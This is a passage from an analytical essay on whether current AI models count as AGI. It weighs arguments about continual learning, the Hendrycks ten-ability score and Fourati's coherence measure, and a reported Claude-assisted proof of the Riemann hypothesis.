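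This is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine things it had learned separately, but not that it kept learning, and the paper didn't present it as such. According to the technology news site WinBuzzer (2023), the paper listed long-term memory, continual learning and adapting to a particular person or organisation among the abilities GPT-4 lacked. If Down To Earth was referring to this paper when it said GPT-4 learned from experience, it claimed more than the researchers did.

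Bubeck also explained why success in tests designed for people can be misleading. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, but such interviews don't test whether candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, because nearly all people will.

The same year, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared current models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers far outdid it. ENIAC was general because people could program it for new tasks, and they think in-context learning makes language models general in much the same way. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a language model can attempt any task someone describes to it, including tasks its designers never thought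 of.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think a good test should settle whether a system is intelligent, and that if a test doesn't, someone should improve it. They reject the view of some critics that a system has to work in a certain way to count as intelligent, whatever it can do. By their standard, fixed weights alone are no reason to deny that a chatbot is intelligent. But a test could fairly last for weeks, and the chatbots of 2023 would have failed any part that depended on remembering the first week.

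Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most systematic case for general intelligence in large language models in *Nature* in February 2026. Their fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. They judged that the leading models had reached the second tier, and argued that we credit people with general intelligence on far weaker evidence.

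This comparison is less fair than it looks, because when an adult holds an ordinary conversation, we can assume much else about them, including that they will remember it tomorrow. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that what we can infer from someone's answers depends on what we know about how they produced them, since in principle an enormous look-up table could give the same answers without any intelligence. A chatbot produces its answers differently from a person, so good answers in one area are weaker evidence about its other abilities.

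Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they hadn't seen before. That doesn't mean the birds could reason flexibly about anything else. In their view, AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on fixed tests can't establish. Part of this objection is out of date, because models now do well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, but it still applies to work that lasts for months.

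Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026 and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, but gave no argument. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Nvidia profits when people believe its chips produce AGI, which doesn't make Huang wrong but is a reason to want evidence from someone else. Also on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

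Huang hasn't kept to one standard either. In March he said AGI existed in the sense that an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, though Fortune (2026) reports that he added the company needn't stay that valuable. On an earnings call that summer, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but argues that Marcus sets the bar too high. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have listed ten things an AGI should be able to do. Roytburg mentions two of them: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do, and mastering a new video game within hours,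 which a great many could. Only the second is a reasonable demand for human-level intelligence, and it is a test of learning.

### The case that the missing learning is decisive

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, answered Huang by defining AGI as AI that learns continuously. He had been planning a home server with help from Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January 2026. Memory chips were already expensive then, and they cost far more by August. Claude kept basing its recommendations on the old prices and urging Thompson to wait for the new prices to fall.

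The story shows that out-of-date weights can cause problems for a user. It is weaker evidence that the weights have to change, because a web search could have put the current prices into the context. If Claude kept doubting the prices after it had them, the problem was how it used its context, as when a chatbot repeats 1931 after Maria has corrected it.

Thompson also considered whether AGI might have arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, whose harness lets a model write notes and read them later. He decided that this only simulates continuous learning, but added that the distinction may not matter much in practice, since people too have made most of their progress by writing things down.

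François Chollet goes further than Thompson and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. On this view, a system's many skills may only show that it has had a huge amount of training. The *Nature* article rejects this view, arguing in a passage quoted by a commenter on Daily Nous that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good at chess as one who needed a single year. That is true, but Chollet could still say that the faster learner is more intelligent. If the rules of chess changed every two years, only the faster learner would have time to master the game.

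Richard Sutton holds that intelligence depends on learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A language model with fixed weights stops doing this when its training ends. Sutton thinks the problem of forgetting can be solved, so he evidently sees the lack of continued learning as a fixable fault in current designs.

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks people become more capable mostly through experience in their field, and expects continual learning to be the main source of further improvement even after AGI. But he doesn't expect a sudden breakthrough. In a late 2025 essay, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which researchers are still improving years after GPT-3. He predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning the following year, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

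Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had already disputed Patel's emphasis on this, arguing that models may not need to learn as people do if developers give them better context and memory. Some of his readers weren't persuaded. One compared a chatbot with a memory feature to an amnesiac who relies on a very long diary, and pointed out that people retain a great deal they never put into words. Another said that a high-school biology student who becomes a doctoral candidate ten years later knows more, but has also become better at deciding how to approach a problem.

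In 2026, models learned a board game from their own notes, which supports Lambert's view, at least for ten games' worth of practice. It is unknown whether notes could also replace ten years of study. To test whether current training is leading in that direction, one of Patel's readers made the useful suggestion of checking whether models trained on a wider variety of tasks also learn new ones faster after release. Small regression models do this once their training includes enough different rules.

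### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues score intelligence out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities, rather than treating any one ability as the whole of it. They took the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
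| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

To test long-term memory storage, an assessor gives the system some information, then starts a new session with external tools such as web search switched off. The system might have to repeat a phone number or match a name to a face after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In one test, which closely resembles Maria's correction, a user mentions a change in body weight, and a week later the system has to use the new figure to calculate the user's body mass index.

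ChatGPT already had a memory feature when GPT-5 scored zero on memory, so the assessors evidently gave the feature no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document searches as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. They suggest that a real memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But their tests describe only what a system should remember, and a saved note could easily hold a phone number or someone's new body weight. An assessor who counted the memory feature as part of the system would probably give a 2026 chatbot several of the ten points.

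The total is a simple sum of ten abilities worth 10 points each, so failing completely at one lowers it by at most 10 points. A system that was perfect at everything else but forgot every conversation would score 90. GPT-5 scores 57, and a perfect memory would raise it only to 67. Even if storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 57 × 70/90, or about 44. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a disabling kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

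Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up at all, because this lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where each s is a score out of 100 and a lower p gives more influence to the weakest abilities. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, √(90 × 10) = 30. With p = −1, it gives 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58 (his starting total is a point higher than the published one) to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

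The principle is sound, since a person who forgot everything overnight would struggle in almost any job, however good they were at mathematics. The exact scores are much less meaningful. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given about 8. If GPT-5 scored 30 out of 100 for storage, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55. The result would therefore depend heavily on whether an assessor gave the memory feature any credit.

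Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the two scales to match. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 per cent on the same test, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November, but it would be rash to conclude that Astra has no serious weaknesses left.

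The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no official score. GPT-5 missed the single point for adaptation, which the definition links to ARC-AGI-3, but newer models might well gain it. In 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* applied another published scale, on which current systems count as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said early in the year that AGI could arrive in five years. By October he expected it within two or three, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*.

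### How far human learning is the right comparison

Many of these arguments depend on the assumption that people learn in a way that chatbots don't. The differences are real, but some are deeper than others, and AGI doesn't require a machine to share every feature of human learning.

People learn language from far less data than models do. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 110 million in 15 years. A model trained on a trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, reads several thousand times as much. The philosopher Elisa Freschi concludes in a comment on Daily Nous that babies recognise patterns, whereas language models rely on sheer quantity. But her contrast describes only training, when models acquire their weights. Within a context, a model can learn a new label from a handful of examples or work out an unfamiliar game in a few moves. The difference is therefore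 one of degree, and it varies with the kind of learning. Chollet's definition of intelligence makes learning from little data essential. Other definitions require it only after release, when a model may have to learn a job from the limited material an employer can supply.

Persistence looks more like a difference in kind, because learning the bridge's date changes Maria's brain but leaves a chatbot's weights unchanged. The gap in what they can do, though, is a matter of degree. A chatbot can keep a date in its notes indefinitely, but notes are a much worse way to preserve a skill such as reading old handwriting. Another commenter on Daily Nous, David Duffy, compares chatbots to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble forming new memories, and doesn't think such a deficit shows that someone lacks general intelligence. This is a strong reply to the claim that a system without lasting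 memory can't be intelligent at all. It doesn't help much with OpenAI's definition, since most valuable jobs require people to remember what happened last week. AGI in that sense needs some way to keep what it learns, whether in its weights or elsewhere.

Giving up a false belief is hard for people too, and the *Nature* article is right that human error doesn't rule out intelligence. In 2023, Bubeck noticed that once GPT-4 had made a mistake, the mistake became part of its context and the model would go on defending it. Agents in Continual Learning Bench still held on to wrong beliefs about a database in 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people became less confident and the models mostly didn't. This difference is one of degree, but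 it matters a great deal because a system that doesn't notice weak evidence is unlikely to look for better evidence.

AGI requires the ability to learn from feedback, and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a direct test of it. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person has to work out the rule for sorting cards from being told whether each choice is right or wrong, and the rule changes without warning. An AI system passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 received no credit for this test, which counts for only 1 per cent of the total score.

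People also choose much of what they learn. Maria looked at the parapet because she was curious, whereas developers decide what goes into a model's training and users decide what to ask it. The *Nature* article accepts that models don't set their own goals, but argues that the oracle at Delphi would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this avoids the issue, because a general intelligence should be able to form new goals when its situation changes.

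They may be talking about different things. Having interests of one's own, as Maria does, may well be a difference in kind, but neither OpenAI's definition of AGI nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires it. A worker given a job by someone else still has to decide what to find out, and an AGI would have to do this well. Here models differ from people only in degree. They do explore, but often too little, as when they kept playing the board game with a single type of deck.

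Finally, people can test what they learn against the world. The *Nature* article argues that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking did have a body, and had learned about the world through it. Conner suggests that the more serious form of the objection is about whether a system gets feedback. A system that only reads can learn what people have written about bridges, including their mistakes, but can't check any of it. During pretraining, this was almost a difference in kind between models and people. It has shrunk now that agents can run programs and play games and see the results, and users can show a chatbot a photograph of a carved date. AGI therefore needs some source of correction besides existing text, though it doesn't need a body to get it.

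### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

In 2023 Bubeck said one clear frontier GPT-4 had not crossed was discovering new knowledge, such as proving a theorem that no human knew how to prove. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result and a shorter version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

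Claude's proof is very hard to reconcile with the view that a system with fixed weights can't produce new knowledge. The proof was not in Claude's training data, because nobody had one. If Claude's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as they do in ordinary use, it could keep what it discovered only in its context and files. It could still find a proof because proofs follow from things mathematicians already accept. Someone who knows the axioms doesn't know everything that follows from them, and a system can work out more by reasoning, without first changing its weights. Lean helps by rejecting any step that doesn't follow.

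Before the Riemann proof, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing Terence Tao, they argued that models had mainly searched through existing techniques and recombined them, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Many mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so neglect can't explain why it stayed open. Claude may still have proved it by recombining existing techniques, as human mathematicians often do. But if recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a result can be new knowledge even when it comes from recombination.

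The proof also belongs in or near the highest of the three tiers in the *Nature* article, though Claude didn't produce it alone. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But the proof wouldn't raise a model's mathematics score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points. Their scale measures whether a system has the range of a well-educated adult, which includes remembering the previous day's conversation but not proving the Riemann hypothesis.

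A new conversation with the same version of Claude starts without the proof, just as it starts without Maria's date. The question also came from Bernhard Riemann, more than 160 years earlier. And mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check an answer without evidence from the world, which would be needed to establish when Maria's bridge opened.

The small model that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law shows that a system can make good predictions without a good theory. Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to scientific discovery, according to The Free Press Journal. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Science usually needs both reasoning and observation, and even in this test the system would be working from observations that people had already made.
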